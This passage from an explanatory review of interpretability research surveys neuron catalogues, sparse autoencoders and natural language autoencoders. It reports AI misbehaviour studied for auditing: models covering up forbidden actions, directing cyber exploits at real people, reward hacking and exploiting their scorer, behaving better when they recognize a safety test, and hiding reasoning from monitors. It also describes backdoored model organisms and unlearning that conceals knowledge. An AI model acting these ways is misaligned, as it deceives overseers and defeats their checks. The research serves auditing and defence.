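These results are weaker evidence about the typical neuron, because a search through hundreds of thousands of neurons could find a few good detectors even if most neurons mixed unrelated concepts. The steering result is stronger evidence about what neurons write, because a vector that mixed unrelated concepts would push the model in several directions at once.

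Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of finetuned models with those of the original models. They used "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a known fault. Some had a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. Others had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow kind of bad example, or had picked up a trait by training on seemingly unrelated text from another model. They looked for the neurons behind each behaviour and used them to build auditing methods that work from the weights. Such methods are especially useful for backdoors, because an auditor who only talks to the model may never type the trigger.

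Researchers have found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. If this holds generally, a catalogue of the original model would remain useful for its finetuned versions, and auditors could concentrate on what finetuning had changed.

Their other case study examined public models that had gone through "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. They found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The methods that generalized best seemed to work like a backdoor. A developer who saw only the lower test scores might release such a model believing the knowledge was gone. Here neurons helped explain how a safety measure works, which matters more in practice than beating a classifier by a few points.

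### If neurons mix concepts

If superposition is common, a catalogue of neurons would contain many misleading entries, so researchers would first need to separate the concepts that share neurons. They are still improving sparse autoencoders for this purpose. In June 2026, for example, Kevin Der and colleagues in the Anthropic Fellows Program described turn-averaged sparse autoencoders.

Building larger dictionaries alone would be a poor use of money, given how much current ones leave out and how much they depend on chance. A group that takes this view should first ask for a method that finds nearly the same features on every run and scores worse on an untrained network than on a trained one. Parameter decomposition is a reasonable candidate, though so far researchers have applied it only to small language models.

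The alternative is to train models whose components mix fewer features, such as weight-sparse models, in which most weights are zero. These need far too much compute for anyone to build a leading commercial model this way soon, but they could be useful as test cases. Researchers could work out a small sparse model's circuits by hand, train an ordinary model on the same data, and check whether a method for separating mixed features finds similar mechanisms in the ordinary model.

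### If meaning is spread out

On the distributed view, listing a network's parts will explain less than researchers hope, whether the parts are neurons or learned features. It implies that researchers should study the shapes that activations form, such as the circle that represents the days of the week or the curve that represents line length, and describe the model at levels above its components.

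Fewer people work on this than on taking models apart. The online review page *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on taking models apart, while its companion page, *Other interpretability*, estimates 30 to 60 for a mixture of alternative frameworks and practical projects. Some of these frameworks describe a model as an agent with goals, or as something that holds propositions to be true or false. Others use renormalization, a method from physics that describes a system at a coarser scale by averaging over its fine detail. If renormalization worked for a language model, it would supply the intermediate levels that engineers have for a microprocessor and nobody yet has for a neural network.

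High-level descriptions are hard to check. "The model believes the user is a child" might summarize a real pattern of activity, or it might only fit the answers a researcher happened to read. To tell which, researchers need a measurement that would come out differently if the description were false.

### Teams that stopped waiting

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results on practical tasks. One task was detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activations, did this better than probes that used the autoencoder's features.

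In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader change in the team's work. The team now works directly on problems that stand in the way of making very capable AI safe, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It chooses problems that suit its skills and measures progress by experiment.

The team's motivating example came from Anthropic, where Jack Lindsey's group steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognizing safety tests. Models sometimes recognize such tests and may then behave better than they otherwise would. Researchers can build a steering vector for this by subtracting a model's activations on an ordinary prompt from its activations on a prompt that mentions a test. They don't need a list of the model's parts, but the method assumes that changing the amount of the vector changes only the strength of its effect. That was false for the vector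 Hewitt trained, so researchers need to test several amounts.

Much of this plan would be the same if every neuron were readable, which may help explain why Neel Nanda, who co-wrote it, didn't think Cammarata's essay changed very much.

Anthropic's team made a similar move over the following year. Its two priorities, according to Lindsey, are monitoring for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalize. Developers have relied heavily on reading models' written reasoning, but Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

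Anthropic also had to explain incidents in which its models had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Someone investigating such an incident wants to know what led to one decision and has to report within weeks, so a complete account of the model would arrive too late.

Even Goodfire works on methods that don't depend on its claims about neurons. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating to get a high score instead of doing its task. The researchers found a clear signal in the activations, which the probes can check for while the model runs. Three of them, Matthew Kowal, Thomas McGrath and Owen Lewis, also co-wrote *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.

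### Describing an activation in words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and a dictionary can describe activations only in terms of its own features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both limits by having a language model describe activations in ordinary sentences.

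A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector *h* from the residual stream and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original vector. If its attempt is *ĥ*, training reduces

|*h* − *ĥ*|²

averaged over many activations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when its description leads to a smaller error.

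The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If the average guess has an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction has an error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. Their NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This procedure doesn't require a concept to be a neuron, a direction or a pattern over many units. It also doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, and some early runs produced garbled text while their scores went up. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point in the text. The descriptions therefore start out as another model's guesses, which may bias what they mention later.

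### How the researchers checked the descriptions

A verbalizer could learn to encode information in its choice or order of words that the reconstructor could use but a person would miss. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

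Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checked the descriptions' claims about the text the model had been reading, since these can be compared with the text itself. A substantial share were false, and this share didn't fall with training. One description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain it. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to show whether an individual claim was true.

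Claims about what the model is about to do need a different test. After Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of the "grab it" couplet, the NLA's description mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's activation. The intervention worked about half the time. The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", though some of the lines were odd.

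In another case, researchers rigged the model's calculator to return 492 for an arithmetic question, but the model gave the right answer, 491. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. The NLA produced this hypothesis quickly, and an attribution graph built from sparse features, a slower method that, unlike the NLA, specifies parts, helped to confirm it.

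Claims about whether a model has recognized a test without writing that it has are the hardest to check. Anthropic's researchers looked at descriptions for 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if any description indicated awareness of a test. In a test of destructive actions during coding, they found signs of awareness in 16% of cases, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a popular set of coding problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations. It generally fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards recognizing tests and fell when they steered it away.

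That is good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but not that the 16% figure is exact. The rule of taking 50 tokens and counting any single hit is arbitrary, and the topic of a conversation can also trigger it. In a check of 50 coding conversations at Anthropic, the measure flagged two, and in both the user was designing a test.

Researchers also tried NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that they had trained to pursue a hidden aim. The model exploited supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor with an NLA, but without access to the training data, identified this aim in 12 to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. This is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts on a model known to have a hidden aim.

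The choice of layer also matters. Descriptions from an NLA trained just before the middle of that model included the scoring system, while those from one trained two thirds of the way through included only particular habits. Describing every token in a 10,000-token conversation, at 500 tokens per description, would take about five million tokens of text, so researchers have to choose which tokens to describe.

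NLAs describe what an activation contains at one point, but they don't show how the model computed it, so they don't settle what a network's parts are. Nobody can tell which part of the vector led to a particular claim, and the verbalizer might infer something that the original model had not. Researchers could test this with a neuron catalogue. If they switch off an earlier neuron listed as adding "Colorado" and the NLA stops mentioning Colorado, the catalogue entry and the NLA's description support each other.

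### Work that keeps its value

Test cases with known answers are useful on every view. Researchers have already used the altered Haiku model to compare sparse autoencoders, NLAs and plain conversation, and they could now add neurons or subcomponents to the comparison. Controls such as random networks and random directions are also useful on every view, because they show when a method would produce a convincing result even when there is nothing to find.

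Methods for finding out what a vector does later in the network also carry over. Purvi Goel and colleagues at Anthropic studied two learned features that both seemed to stand for "green". Suppressing one changed a model's answer about the colour of grass to "Red", while suppressing the other left the answer unchanged. The second feature connected to later features for the codes that specify colours on web pages, and suppressing it changed the answer when the question was about the code for green.

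The researchers then tested whether such connections help in general. They made ten groups of similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. In each group, only one feature affected the model's answer. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random guessing gives 0.5. Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing, when it was given only the texts that activated each feature most. Its score improved to 0.381 when it was also given the later features that each feature connects to.

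The gain is modest and the test was small, but the method should work for any vector in the residual stream, including a neuron's output. The result also suggests that catalogues of either kind need more than a list of activating texts.

### What a wrong bet would cost

If neurons turn out to be mixtures, describing them would waste fairly little money, but relying on the descriptions could do much more harm. If a description covers a neuron's common function but omits a rare one, a monitor based on it will miss the rare one, and an auditor may declare a model safe because every description looks harmless. That would defeat one of the original purposes of this research, which, as testingthewaters points out, was to anticipate problems nobody had seen yet.

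If researchers separated neurons that didn't need it, the main loss would be their time. Half of a group of 150 researchers working on it for two years would spend 150 researcher-years. Much of the work would still be useful, because the residual stream probably needs separating even if the neurons don't, and researchers can apply many of the same attribution and steering methods to neurons.

A group can reduce this risk by trying neurons first, since they require no extra training, and using a dictionary only if it does better on the task at hand. For a fair comparison, the group should take the neurons from the middle of the MLP layer, as Arora and colleagues did.

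If the distributed view is right but few people pursue it, researchers may finish large catalogues and still be unable to explain how the entries combine. If it is wrong, a study of the geometry of a model's representations of weekdays would still describe those representations correctly, but many such studies might never add up to an explanation of a whole model.

DeepMind and Anthropic are also taking a risk with their practical programmes. A probe for cheating is most reliable on cheating that resembles its training examples, and an NLA can leave out something an auditor needs to know. If models eventually become capable enough to avoid the behaviours that developers test for, developers may want a much fuller account of how the models work, and a team that has stopped building one can't produce it in a few months.
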